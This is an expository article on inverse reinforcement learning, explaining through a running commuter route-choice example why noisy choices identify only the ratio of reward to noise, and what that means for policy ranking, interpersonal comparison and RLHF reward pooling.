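# Inverse reinforcement learning with an unknown rationality level: the scale ambiguity between reward and noise

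## The choice model and the inference problem

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from a record of its choices. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes down a reward, a number for how good each step is, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. But often nobody can write the reward down. For example, a driver can show a good route to work far more easily than she can state how many minutes a toll is worth to her. Inverse methods take her trips as data and look for a reward that would explain them.

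Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first algorithms for the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They identified the main difficulty as degeneracy, meaning that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is always one of them, because it makes every behaviour optimal. Researchers have nonetheless applied inverse reinforcement learning at large scale. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

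### The decision problem

A commuter's drive from home to her office can be modelled as a Markov decision process. The motorway takes 30 minutes. The old road takes 10 minutes to reach a junction, where she chooses between River Street and Station Street, each of which takes another 20 minutes. The states are home, the junction and the office, and the actions are the roads she can take out of each. The transition probability P(s′|s,a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. Here these probabilities are all 0 or 1, but a level crossing that closed one morning in five would introduce a probability of 0.2. The reward r(s,a) is what she gains or loses by taking action a in state s, say −1 for every minute of driving. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step she has to wait for it. For a half-hour trip, γ = 1 is adequate.

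A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. A perfect planner can find the best policy from the Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ max Q(s′,a′) ]

Q(s,a) is the total reward she can expect if she takes action a now and chooses as well as possible afterwards. E averages over the next state s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. She takes the action with the highest Q, so unless there is a tie, she always does the same thing in the same state.

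*Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) uses ten years of records from Harold Zurcher, who decided when to replace the engines in the buses of Madison, Wisconsin. If mileage were all that mattered, an optimal Zurcher would replace every engine of a given type at the same mileage. But in a group of 37 buses of the same model and year, he replaced engines at between 121,300 and 387,300 miles. A single threshold can't produce that spread under any choice of reward, so the model needs some source of variation.

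### Noisy choice, once and in sequence

The usual repair is to make choices probabilistic. For a one-off choice among options with values v(a), a noisily rational agent picks option a with probability

P(a) = exp(v(a)/τ) / Σ exp(v(b)/τ)

where the sum runs over every option b. Economists call the rule multinomial logit, machine learners call it softmax, and an agent who follows it is Boltzmann-rational. The temperature τ is the noise level: near 0 the agent nearly always picks the best option, and as τ grows she approaches uniform random choice. Its inverse, β = 1/τ, is the rationality coefficient.

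Dividing one option's probability by another's cancels the sum. The logarithm of what remains is the log-odds:

log( P(a)/P(b) ) = (v(a) − v(b)) / τ

Setting the junction aside, suppose the commuter chooses between a 30-minute route and a 35-minute one. With τ = 5, the log-odds of taking the faster route are 1, so she takes it on 73 per cent of mornings. With τ = 1 she takes it on more than 99 per cent of mornings, and with τ = 50 on about 52 per cent.

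Sequences are harder, because the value of turning onto the old road depends on what she will do at the junction, and she will be noisy there too. The soft Bellman equation handles this by replacing the maximum with a smoothed version of it:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ τ log Σ exp(Q(s′,a′)/τ) ]

As before, r(s,a) is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor and E is the average over next states. The sum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The term τ log Σ exp(Q/τ) is the soft value of the next state. It lies between the largest Q and the largest Q plus τ times the logarithm of the number of actions, and it approaches the ordinary maximum as τ goes to 0. The agent then chooses by softmax, with Q(s,a) in place of v(a). *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that for γ below 1 the equation has exactly one solution, and that repeated substitution converges to it from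 any starting guess. With γ = 1 on a road network with loops, the sum over routes that repeat those loops can diverge even when every road has a negative reward.

With τ = 5, the junction, which leads to two 20-minute streets, has a soft value of −20 + 5 log 2, or about −16.5. From home, the old road is therefore worth about −26.5 and the motorway −30. The log-odds of taking the old road are log 2, so she takes it two mornings in three and then splits evenly between the streets. She therefore uses each of the three routes a third of the time.

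That equal split distinguishes the soft equation from an older method, which feeds ordinary optimal values into the softmax. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) illustrate the difference with a three-route map of the same shape in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Under the older method, both roads out of home are worth −30, so the motorway gets 50 per cent and each street 25, although all three routes take equally long. They also compared the two models on GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, with 7,403 trips held back for testing. The most likely route under their own model matched 78.8 per cent of the distance driven, only slightly more than the older method's 77.3. The difference in the average log-probability of the real routes was larger, at −6.85 against −7.91, which makes a typical route nearly three times as probable under their model. These results measure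 prediction and don't establish how the drivers chose their routes.

### Fitting a reward when the noise level is known

Suppose an analyst knows the commuter's τ but not her reward. She writes the reward as θ·f(s,a), a weight vector θ applied to known features f such as minutes, tolls and turns. The likelihood of θ is the probability that the model gives to the recorded choices:

L(θ) = Π π(a|s; θ), with one factor for each recorded choice

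The best-fitting θ maximizes L. For a single choice between known options, the gradient of log L with respect to θ is 1/τ times the difference between the feature totals in the data and the totals expected under the model, so fitting means adjusting θ until the two totals match.

In the earlier example of the 30-minute and 35-minute routes, the commuter takes the faster route on 73 of 100 mornings, so she spends 135 more minutes on the road than she had to. Let θ be her dislike of a minute of travel, and assume τ is known to be 5. With θ = 0.5, the model predicts about 189 wasted minutes, which is too many, so θ must be higher. With θ = 1, it predicts 134.5, and the exact optimum is slightly lower, at 0.99. If the analyst had assumed τ = 10, the same mornings would have given a θ of about 2, which illustrates the scale ambiguity.

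Matching features also works for whole trips, but each trial θ requires solving the soft Bellman equation again. Rust used an inner loop to solve the equation and an outer loop to maximize the likelihood. One evaluation took about four minutes on an IBM PC. Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the destination to get the action probabilities, then forwards from the start to compute how often the driver is expected to take each road under the model. When transitions are deterministic and the reward is linear in θ, every local maximum of their likelihood is also a global maximum.

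An analyst can also estimate a distribution over rewards instead of choosing one. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) multiply a prior over rewards by the likelihood and draw samples from the resulting posterior. They do this because a typical record of behaviour holds too little information to identify a single reward.

### What the noise stands for

The soft value of the junction was −16.5, yet both streets cost 20 minutes. An identity shows where the extra 3.5 comes from:

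τ log Σ exp(Q/τ) = Σ π Q + τ H(π), where H(π) = −Σ π log π

The average over the two streets is −20. H is the entropy of the choice, which measures how spread out the choice is, and the entropy term adds 5 × log 2, or about 3.5 minutes. Whether those 3.5 minutes are worth anything to the commuter depends on why her choices vary.

Perhaps she means to take the best route and sometimes fails, which is how Ramachandran and Amir model choice. Their parameter α expresses confidence in the expert's ability to choose well, and 1/α is the temperature. They treat the 3.5 minutes as fictitious, because a chance to blunder between two equal streets is worth nothing. Their model therefore puts ordinary optimal values into the softmax, which gives 50, 25 and 25. Their formula is the same as everyone else's for a one-off choice and differs only for sequences.

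Economists mostly assume that she makes no mistakes. Each morning she knows things the observer doesn't (a traffic report, a parcel to drop off on Station Street), and these add a private amount ε(a) to the value of each option. In this random utility model, she takes the option with the highest total. If the ε(a) are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, with mean zero and scale τ, the softmax rule follows exactly. Kang gives the short proof. The chance that every total stays below some level x is the product of the separate chances. For Gumbel distributions, that product gives another Gumbel distribution, shifted upward so that its mean is the soft value, and each option's chance of having the highest total is its softmax probability. The 3.5 minutes are now a real benefit, the average amount she gains from being free to take whichever street suits the morning.

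Rust argued that the noise should be something the agent sees and the statistician does not. He thought it inconsistent to model an agent as solving a planning problem and then add an error term to fit the data, because the agent is assumed to optimise in the theory but to depart from the optimum at random in the statistical model. This is a good argument against careless error terms, but weak evidence that people don't make mistakes. Some agents plainly do make them, such as the simulated learners on which Ramachandran and Amir tested their method, which were stopped before they had finished learning.

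Machine learning researchers often assume instead that the agent prefers varied behaviour. She receives her reward plus a bonus of τH(π) at every step, which is called entropy regularisation. Choosing probabilities q(a) to maximise Σ q(a)Q(a) + τH(q) requires Q(a) − τ log q(a) to be the same for every action, which again gives softmax. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own policies. They point to work by Matějka and McKay in which entropy measures the effort of gathering information about the options, though this interpretation so far covers only one-off choices. Ziebart and colleagues maximised entropy so that the observer would assume no preference among routes beyond what the feature totals imply, without claiming that people prefer varied behaviour.

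Private shocks and a taste for variety thus yield the same soft Bellman equation and the same policy. Kang's equivalence theorem implies that no amount of recorded states and actions can distinguish the two explanations. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) state the consequence in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of transport models: "Formal equivalence does not imply inferential equivalence."

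The difference matters when someone acts on the result. If the city closes Station Street and the commuter's variation came from mistakes, she loses nothing, since every route still takes 30 minutes. If the variation came from private reasons, she loses the equivalent of two minutes each morning (5 × log 1.5), because she can no longer take that street on the days it suits her. A navigation app that always chose by the fitted reward would help a driver who makes mistakes, but it would override a driver's private reasons, such as having a parcel to deliver.

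### One model in two literatures

The psychologist Duncan Luce derived the softmax rule from axioms about choice in 1959, before either field used it for planning. In 1964 the economist Daniel McFadden connected Luce's rule to the economic theory of utility while helping a graduate student with data on how California's highway department routed its freeways. His account in Access Magazine credits Thurstone and Marschak as well as Luce, and it starts from differences in people's tastes, which make choices look probabilistic to an observer. Rust extended McFadden's model from single choices to sequences, under the name dynamic discrete choice. In a footnote written thirteen years before Ng and Russell's paper, he described his task as solving the "inverse" problem.

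Machine learning researchers arrived at the same model independently. Ng and Russell began with optimal behaviour, Ramachandran and Amir introduced softmax choice in 2007, and Ziebart and colleagues followed with maximum entropy in 2008. The 2008 method was only approximate when actions have random outcomes. Its 2010 successor, maximum causal entropy, counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices and leads exactly to the soft Bellman equation. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) called it the most popular formulation in the field at that time.

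Rawat and Rust compare the two traditions and find maximum causal entropy "nearly isomorphic" to Rust's model. The match holds only if the private shocks are Gumbel-distributed, add to the reward, and do not carry over from one period to the next except through the observed state. Rust himself called the last assumption strong. Economists mostly want to predict how people will respond to a new policy, such as a change in Denmark's car taxes, while machine learning researchers mostly want to train a system from demonstrations.

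Different fields still use different notation, and the meaning of β varies among them. In much machine-learning work on human choice, β is the rationality coefficient, 1/τ. In economics it is nearly always the discount factor, so a reader who takes β = 0.99 in an economics paper for a rationality coefficient will misread the model. Transport researchers use β for the weights on time and cost.

| Source | Noise level (τ) | Discount factor (γ) |
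|---|---|---|
| Rust | fixed at 1 | β |
| Ramachandran and Amir | 1/α | γ |
| Rawat and Rust | σ | β |
| Kang | λ, set to 1 | β |
| Tran and colleagues | μ | γ |

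## Why choices fix only the ratio of reward to noise

The analyst could not tell whether the commuter's τ is 5 or 10, and so whether her dislike of a minute is about 1 or about 2, no matter how many more mornings they observed. The problem arises even in a single choice between two options, and it extends to sequences of choices if the value function meets one condition.

### One choice between two options

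Suppose an agent picks option A over option B 73.1 per cent of the time. The log-odds are log(0.731/0.269) = 1, so the softmax rule requires

(v(A) − v(B)) / τ = 1

A value gap of 1 with τ = 1 satisfies this equation, and so does a gap of 10 with τ = 10. In general, if a reward and a temperature fit the choices, multiplying both by any k above 0 fits them equally well. (A negative temperature would describe an agent who picks the worst option most often.) Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, describe this scale ambiguity as an inability to distinguish a highly rational agent in a low-stakes game from a highly irrational agent in a high-stakes one. The commuter might barely mind a five-minute delay and choose carefully, or mind it a lot and choose carelessly, and she would take the slow route equally often either way.

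More data of the same kind only make the estimate of the ratio more precise. After 100 choices with this share, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.56 to 1.44, and after 10,000 choices from about 0.96 to 1.04. With unlimited choices the analyst would know that the ratio is exactly 1, but gaps of 1 and 10 would both still fit. The model therefore lacks strong identifiability, which a larger sample cannot fix. Canen and Ramsay (2023), in *Quantifying Theory in Politics*, formally define a model as identified if no two parameter values produce the same distribution of observable data. One of their examples is a yes-or-no choice with noise of unknown scale, where even an infinite sample leaves the coefficients undetermined.

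New options don't help either, as long as the noise level stays the same. With a linear reward, each pair of options a and b gives one equation:

θ·(f(a) − f(b)) = τ log( P(a)/P(b) )

Multiplying θ and τ by k multiplies both sides by k, so a solution remains a solution however many such equations the analyst collects.

Choices always leave a single number undetermined, even in models with several noise levels. In *Nested logit*, Hess (2026) works through a model that transport researchers use to group similar options into nests, each with its own scale (an inverse temperature). Multiplying every scale by c and dividing every coefficient by c leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The analyst must therefore fix exactly one scale, however many levels of nests there are, and which one she fixes affects only the units.

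### Sequences of choices

In a sequence, τ appears in two places: in the softmax rule and inside the soft value of the next state. Let Q solve the soft Bellman equation for reward r and temperature τ. To see what happens when both are multiplied by k, try kQ as the solution of the scaled problem:

kr(s,a) + γ E[ kτ log Σ exp(kQ(s′,a′)/(kτ)) ]

= k ( r(s,a) + γ E[ τ log Σ exp(Q(s′,a′)/τ) ] )

= kQ(s,a)

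The two k's cancel inside the exponential, and k factors out everywhere else. When γ is below 1, the equation has only one solution, so kQ must be the soft Q-function of the scaled problem. (The commuter's trip has γ = 1 but no loops, so working backwards from the office gives the same result.) The agent then applies softmax to kQ/(kτ), which equals Q/τ, so every action keeps its probability.

Suppose the city widens the motorway, cutting the trip to 25 minutes, while both routes along the old road still take 30. With a reward of −1 per minute and τ = 5, the motorway is worth −25 and the old road about −26.5. The log-odds of taking the motorway are 0.31, so the commuter takes it on 57.6 per cent of mornings. With a reward of −2 per minute and τ = 10, the values are −50 and about −53.1. The gap and the temperature have both doubled, so the share is still 57.6 per cent.

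There is also a shorter proof. The policy maximises expected total reward plus τ times expected total entropy, both discounted. Multiplying the reward and τ by k multiplies this whole objective by k, so the same policy remains optimal. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses this argument to show that changing the entropy weight is equivalent to rescaling the reward.

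They prove the same for agents who apply softmax to the ordinary optimal Q-function, as Ramachandran and Amir assumed. This case is easier, because the ordinary Bellman equation does not contain τ. For k above 0, the maximum of kQ is k times the maximum of Q, so

kr(s,a) + γ E[ max kQ(s′,a′) ] = k ( r(s,a) + γ E[ max Q(s′,a′) ] ) = kQ(s,a)

The softmax rule then divides kQ by kτ, and the probabilities are again unchanged.

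For the soft agent, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove something stronger. Take any policy that gives every action a positive probability, any τ above 0 and any function v of the state. Then the reward

r(s,a) = τ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[ v(s′) ]

makes that policy optimal, with v as its soft value. If the analyst puts no restrictions on the reward, therefore, every temperature can explain every such policy perfectly. Cao and colleagues treat τ as known. The freedom to choose v is a separate, additive ambiguity, related to reward shaping, and it remains even then.

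### The entropy weight must move with the temperature

The proof for the soft agent relies on τ being both the temperature in the softmax rule and the weight on entropy in the soft value, so that multiplying τ by k multiplies both. If the entropy weight stays fixed while the temperature changes, k no longer factors out and the scaling fails.

When the noise stands for private reasons, the condition holds because the entropy term is then a real gain, measured in the unit of reward. An agent who uses ordinary optimal values also satisfies it, because her entropy weight is 0 and stays 0 when multiplied by k. However, engineers who train robots with an entropy bonus often keep the weight fixed. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) warns that the scale of the reward then affects the trade-off between reward and randomness, so engineers have to tune it for each environment.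 In ordinary reinforcement learning, the optimal policy does not depend on that scale.

The condition seems to fail in the first equation of *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022), which is its formula for demonstrations. The paper defines the policy as a softmax of βQ, but the value of a state as the expectation of Q − log π. Since −log π averages to the entropy, the entropy weight is 1 whatever β is. The usual form is Q − (1/β) log π, and the two agree only at β = 1. This may just be a slip in notation. In the paper's formula for comparisons between two trajectories, β and the reward appear only as a product, so the ambiguity is exact there.

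If an analyst took the printed formula literally, she could appear to solve the problem. Let θ be the commuter's dislike of a minute, with the motorway still at 25 minutes. Under the usual model, her log-odds of taking the motorway are 5βθ − log 2, which depend only on the product βθ. Under the printed formula they are β(5θ − log 2), which depend on β separately:

| θ | β | Motorway share, usual model | Motorway share, printed formula |
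|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 57.6% | 57.6% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 57.6% | 70.3% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 57.6% | 71.7% |

Suppose the analyst has learned from one-off choices that βθ is 0.2, and then observes a motorway share of 57.6 per cent. The only solution to the printed formula is then β = 1. The formula gives the same answer for every commuter who follows the usual model, whether her temperature is 5 or 500, because setting β = 1 and dividing her reward by her temperature always reproduces her choices. It normalises reward by making one unit of entropy worth one unit of reward, so the resulting β is not evidence about how carefully she chooses.

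Even this apparent identification depends on restricting the reward, in this case to a single weight on minutes. If the reward could take any value for every state, action and time step, an analyst could choose any β, set Q equal to (1/β) log π, and calculate a reward that fits the choices.

### What survives the ambiguity

Multiplying the reward by a positive number k preserves order, so the choices still determine which options the agent values more. They also determine the ratios between weights. Suppose a commuter's log-odds of taking a route fall by 0.2 for each extra minute and by 0.6 for each extra euro of toll. Then a euro is worth three minutes to her, whatever the value of k. The noiseless optimal policy also stays the same, since the action with the highest Q also has the highest kQ.

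Skalse and Abate's theorems extend this to whole policies. If an analyst assumes the wrong temperature but the model is otherwise correct, then with unlimited data she will still infer a reward that ranks all policies in the right order for that environment. This holds even if the agent's temperature depends on the reward, for example if the agent takes more care when more is at stake.

When the agent makes a sequence of choices, the analyst must read these rankings from the fitted reward, not from how often the agent takes each action. If the motorway took 28 minutes, it would be the fastest way to work, but with θ = 1 and τ = 5 the commuter would take it on only 43 per cent of mornings. Each of the old road's two streets is slower, but together they give the old road a higher soft value. This holds for every scaled version of her reward.

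The choices do not determine the size of the reward or the temperature separately. The analyst can tell that a euro matters as much to the commuter as three minutes, but not whether the commuter cares much about either.

### Uniform and error-free choices

If an agent picks each of two options half the time, the log-odds are 0 and so is the ratio. She may be indifferent, or her temperature may be so high that it hides a strong preference. Virk and colleagues have to exclude uniform behaviour from their identification theorem because it doesn't determine even the direction of θ. Nearly uniform behaviour is a similar problem in practice. If the commuter takes the faster of two routes on 52 of 100 mornings, the estimated log-odds are 0.08 with a standard error of 0.2, so the analyst can't confidently say which route she prefers.

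Non-uniform choices can also be uninformative. On the original map, with its three equally long routes, the commuter's log-odds of log 2 for the old road came entirely from the number of streets, so any values of θ and τ would have produced the same log-odds.

At the other extreme, suppose she takes the faster route on all 100 mornings. If the ratio of the value gap to τ is 1, the probability of this is about 2.5 in 100 trillion. The probability rises to 51 per cent at a ratio of 5 and 99.5 per cent at a ratio of 10. A larger ratio always fits better, so the likelihood has no maximum and the fitted ratio grows without limit.

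Ghosal and colleagues state that if a person never errs, her true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate for any assumed β. This can't be right if the size of the reward is free, because doubling the true reward makes each of her choices more probable. It also doesn't hold in general when all weight vectors have length 1. Suppose the commuter dislikes both minutes and tolls, and the analyst sees her choose the faster of two routes with the same toll. The vector that makes her choice most probable puts all its weight on minutes, whereas her true reward also puts some on tolls. Her true reward ranks the chosen route first, but so do many others.

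Perfect choices also reveal less about trade-offs than noisy ones, because they give the analyst only inequalities. A commuter who always pays a one-euro toll to save five minutes shows only that five minutes are worth more to her than a euro. If she sometimes declines, and sometimes takes the slower of two free routes, the two frequencies together determine her exchange rate between time and money. Rescaling the reward still leaves behaviour unchanged when choices are perfect, as *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes, although there is no longer a temperature to rescale with it.

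### The ridge in the likelihood

An analyst who tries to estimate θ and τ together meets the ambiguity as a flat ridge. The table gives the log-likelihood of the commuter's 73 fast mornings out of 100, when the slower route takes five minutes longer:

| | τ = 2.5 | τ = 5 | τ = 10 | τ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.5 | **−58.3** | −60.9 | −64.3 | −66.6 |
| θ = 1 | −66.7 | **−58.3** | −60.9 | −64.3 |
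| θ = 2 | −109.8 | −66.7 | **−58.3** | −60.9 |
| θ = 4 | −216.0 | −109.8 | −66.7 | **−58.3** |

Values are constant along the diagonal and fall on both sides of it. With a hundred times as many mornings and the same share, they would fall a hundred times as steeply but still be constant along the diagonal.

The ridge has practical consequences for software. Since the log-likelihood ℓ is the same at (kθ, kτ) for every k, its derivative with respect to k is 0, which at k = 1 gives

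θ ∂ℓ/∂θ + τ ∂ℓ/∂τ = 0

The gradient is therefore always at right angles to the line from the origin. An optimiser that follows it in small steps never changes θ² + τ², so the starting point determines the scale of the answer. It ends near θ = 0.28 and τ = 1.39 if it starts from θ = τ = 1, and near θ = 2.8 and τ = 13.9 if it starts from θ = τ = 10. Both answers fit equally well, and the usual standard errors do not exist for either, because the likelihood has no curvature along the ridge. A penalty on large weights, a common way to stabilise a fit, does not pick out a sensible scale either. With τ free, the optimiser can reduce the penalty without worsening the fit by shrinking θ and τ together towards 0.

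A Bayesian analysis does produce a definite answer, but the prior supplies the missing part. Write ρ for the ratio θ/τ. The likelihood depends only on ρ, so Bayes' rule gives

p(τ | ρ, data) = p(τ | ρ)

Once the ratio θ/τ is known, any further belief about τ depends only on the prior. Suppose an analyst thinks that τ is equally likely to be 1 or 5 and, independently, that θ is 1 with probability 90 per cent and 0.2 with probability 10 per cent. Unlimited data then establish that the ratio is 0.2. This leaves two possibilities, θ = 0.2 with τ = 1 and θ = 1 with τ = 5, and the second is nine times as probable. Her belief in τ = 5 has risen from 50 to 90 per cent, a figure that comes from her prior on θ, although the rise looks like learning about the noise. Given the same data, a colleague with the opposite prior on θ would put the probability of τ = 5 at 10 per cent.

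Ghosal and colleagues suggest in passing that one could fit β to choices made for an unknown reward by "marginalizing over r", which means averaging the likelihood over a prior on rewards. The fitted β then depends on the scale of rewards under that prior. Their experiments fix this scale by giving every reward vector length 1.

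## Which uses of an inferred reward need its absolute size

Whether the ambiguity matters depends on how the analyst will use the reward. An easy check is to double both θ and τ, which doesn't change the probability of any recorded choice, and see whether the answer she needs changes.

| Use of the inferred reward | Effect of doubling θ and τ |
|---|---|
| Imitating the agent | None |
| Ranking policies | Every value doubles, but the order stays the same |
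| Optimising the reward alone | Same best policy |
| Predicting the agent after stakes or noise change by a known factor | None |
| Adding a fine, a machine's running cost or another person's reward | The added term counts for half as much |
| Deciding whether a question is worth its cost | The benefit of asking doubles, but the cost does not |
| Carrying τ to a task whose reward is already known | Predicted choices there become noisier |

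### Uses that need only the ratio

An app that imitates the commuter only has to choose each road as often as she does, and the ratio determines those frequencies. The app could also copy the frequencies directly, without using a reward. Rawat and Rust point out that a reward is needed to judge whether a new policy makes people better off, or to predict how they will respond to a policy with no close precedent.

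Ranking policies and finding the best one require a reward but not its absolute size, since multiplying the reward by a positive constant preserves the policies' order. This also holds in a new environment. If the level crossing starts closing more often, the best route is still the same under the fitted reward and its double. The additive ambiguity is a bigger problem here, because two rewards that differ by a shaping term can lead to different best routes once the transition probabilities change, although some predictions stay the same.

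The ratio of reward to noise is also enough to predict the effect of changing either one by a known factor. If heavy snow doubled the gap between the commuter's two routes from five minutes to ten, her log-odds of taking the faster route would double from 1 to 2, and she would take it on 88 per cent of mornings instead of 73. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates less reliable human raters by doubling their temperature, which is equivalent to halving every difference in reward. A rater who was right 90 per cent of the time is then right 75 per cent of the time, whatever her original temperature was.

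Predicting the effect of a change in τ by a known amount does require the absolute scale. If tiredness adds 3 to the commuter's τ, her share of fast mornings falls from 73 to 65 per cent with an initial τ of 5, but only to 68 per cent with an initial τ of 10.

### Adding something measured in another unit

Suppose the analyst wants to state the reward in euros but has only seen the commuter choose between free routes. Her choices fit a value of €1 a minute with τ = €5 and a value of €2 a minute with τ = €10 equally well. The city now plans a €7 charge on the faster route, which saves her five minutes. If a minute is worth €1 to her, the charge exceeds the value of the time saved, and she will take the faster route on 40 per cent of mornings. If a minute is worth €2, the time saved is worth more than the charge, and she will take it on 57 per cent. The analyst also can't tell from her choices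 whether a delivery robot that saves her five minutes at a running cost of €7 is a good purchase, which it is only if a minute is worth more than €1.40 to her.

The problem disappears if her choices already involved money. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (Hess, 2026) shows that a factor multiplying all the weights cancels out of every willingness to pay. In the earlier example with tolls, a euro was worth three minutes to the commuter. A €7 charge would therefore count as much as 21 minutes, and she would take the faster route on only about 4 per cent of mornings. The analyst can forecast this without knowing τ.

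Language model training contains a less obvious added term. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward to people's choices between pairs of responses, and then train the model to produce responses with a high reward. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the training also penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. If c is the weight on this penalty, the ideal result is

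π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/c)

where π₀(y) is the original probability of response y and r(y) is its reward. Take two responses that the original model gave equally often, and let c = 1. A reward gap of 1 raises the better response to 73 per cent, and a gap of 2 raises it to 88 per cent. An engineer who chooses c by trial and error can ignore the scale of the reward, since doubling both r and c changes nothing. But if she keeps an old value of c with a new reward on a different scale, she will train a different model.

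Deciding whether to ask the user a question can also require the reward's absolute size. Suppose a navigation app thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that River Street suits the commuter better today, by the equivalent of five minutes, and a 40 per cent chance that Station Street does, by the same amount. Without asking, the app will choose River Street, so an accurate answer would prevent a five-minute mistake 40 per cent of the time and is worth two minutes on average. That is either €2 or €4, depending on the scale. If the analyst values the interruption at €3, she can't tell whether the app should ask. If the only drawback is half a minute of the commuter's time, the app should ask at either scale, because the drawback and the benefit are both in minutes.

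### Carrying a temperature to another task

Measuring τ once and reusing it would be convenient. Suppose the analyst uses the τ from the commuter's route choices to predict how often she will fill up at the cheaper of two petrol stations, where she saves €5. The prediction is 73 per cent if τ is €5 and 62 per cent if it is €10.

The analyst could avoid this by comparing ratios across tasks, but she would have to assume that the noise is the same in each task. Suppose the commuter also picks one café over another 73 per cent of the time. If her temperature is the same as on the road, the better café is worth a five-minute drive to her. If her temperature is twice as high when she chooses cafés, it is worth a ten-minute drive. Researchers often reject the assumption of equal noise. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) reviews methods that let β vary with the type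 of feedback, the person giving it and the difficulty of the question.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example where assuming a single temperature looks wrong. Nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with one, and nearly everyone prefers accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. With a single temperature, equal choice frequencies imply equal reward gaps, so the fitted reward treats the two improvements as equally important. They prove that no algorithm that sees only which response won can always find the best language model, because those comparisons don't show how to weigh an improvement on one prompt against a loss on another.

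Asking people how strongly they prefer a response does not necessarily reveal the absolute size of the reward gap. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) examines a dataset in which annotators graded the strength of each preference from 1 to 3. It tests whether stronger grades predict agreement with another annotator, but this test cannot distinguish a larger reward gap from lower noise.

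### Adding two people's rewards

Two people, A and B, must share one option, x or y. A prefers x by 4 and has a temperature of 4. B prefers y by 2 and has a temperature of 1. When they choose separately, A picks x 73 per cent of the time and B picks y 88 per cent of the time.

| | True gap | τ | Gap inferred with τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x by 4 | 4 | x by 1 |
| B | y by 2 | 1 | y by 2 |
| Sum | x by 2 | | y by 1 |

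An analyst who sets τ = 1 for both selects y, although x has the larger true sum. She ranks the options correctly for each person, and her model predicts both people's choices perfectly. Her mistake is to add rewards that are each measured in units of that person's own noise. Given these choices, x has the larger sum whenever A's temperature is more than twice B's. She therefore needs only the ratio of the two temperatures, which she may be able to estimate separately.

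The example assumes that a unit of A's reward can be compared with a unit of B's. The economist Lionel Robbins (1932) denied that any scientific test could establish such a comparison. If two observers disagree about which of two goods A prefers, they can ask him or watch what he chooses. They cannot settle in the same way whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, because A and B may each claim to get more, and a blood test would not measure satisfaction. Robbins imagined a man who insisted that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as other people, and Robbins conceded that nobody could refute him. In the notation used here, the man is claiming k = 10, and his choices would look the same if k were 1. Robbins was willing to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction for reasons of convenience or morality, but not as a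 scientific finding. His 1938 comment *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (reprinted 1997) describes the practical implications of the disagreement as "very slender".

John Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replied that people compare others' utilities all the time, for example when deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. He argued that people's utilities differ because of their genes, education and experience, and that the same psychological laws connect these causes to utility in everyone. A comparison can then be true or false, even if we know little about those laws and often get it wrong. He thought the difficulties were greatly exaggerated for ordinary pleasures and misfortunes, but perhaps insurmountable for something like how much others enjoy a very esoteric form of abstract art.

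Harsanyi also distinguished comparing differences from comparing levels. Choosing between x and y by the sum of A's and B's rewards requires only that their reward differences are in the same unit. Their zero points don't have to match, so adding a constant to A's reward doesn't affect the decision, but multiplying it by a constant can reverse the decision. A rule that gives priority to whoever is worst off, such as John Rawls's, needs comparable levels.

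Harsanyi's position is more plausible for everyday cases, but his comparisons rely on knowledge of people's circumstances and psychology, which choice frequencies don't provide. On either view, the analyst has to get the exchange rate between A and B from another source.

An ethical defence of τ = 1 could start from the just perceivable increment of happiness, an idea from Francis Edgeworth that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng uses in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* to support comparisons between people. If a person's noise came entirely from how finely she perceives her own happiness, setting τ = 1 for everyone would resemble counting these increments equally, and y might be the right choice. But people also choose noisily because they are in a hurry or have private reasons, and neither reveals the size of their smallest perceivable increment.

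### Pooling many raters' preferences

RLHF usually combines choices from many people, and the standard method fits one reward to all of them with τ = 1. If A and B were two raters who compared x and y equally often, x would win only 42.5 per cent of the comparisons, so the pooled reward would favour y. More generally, Halpern and colleagues explain that if each response can receive its own score, the pooled reward ranks responses by their Borda score, the probability of beating a randomly drawn alternative. Borda scoring is an old voting rule based on how often a response wins, not how much each win matters to the person choosing.

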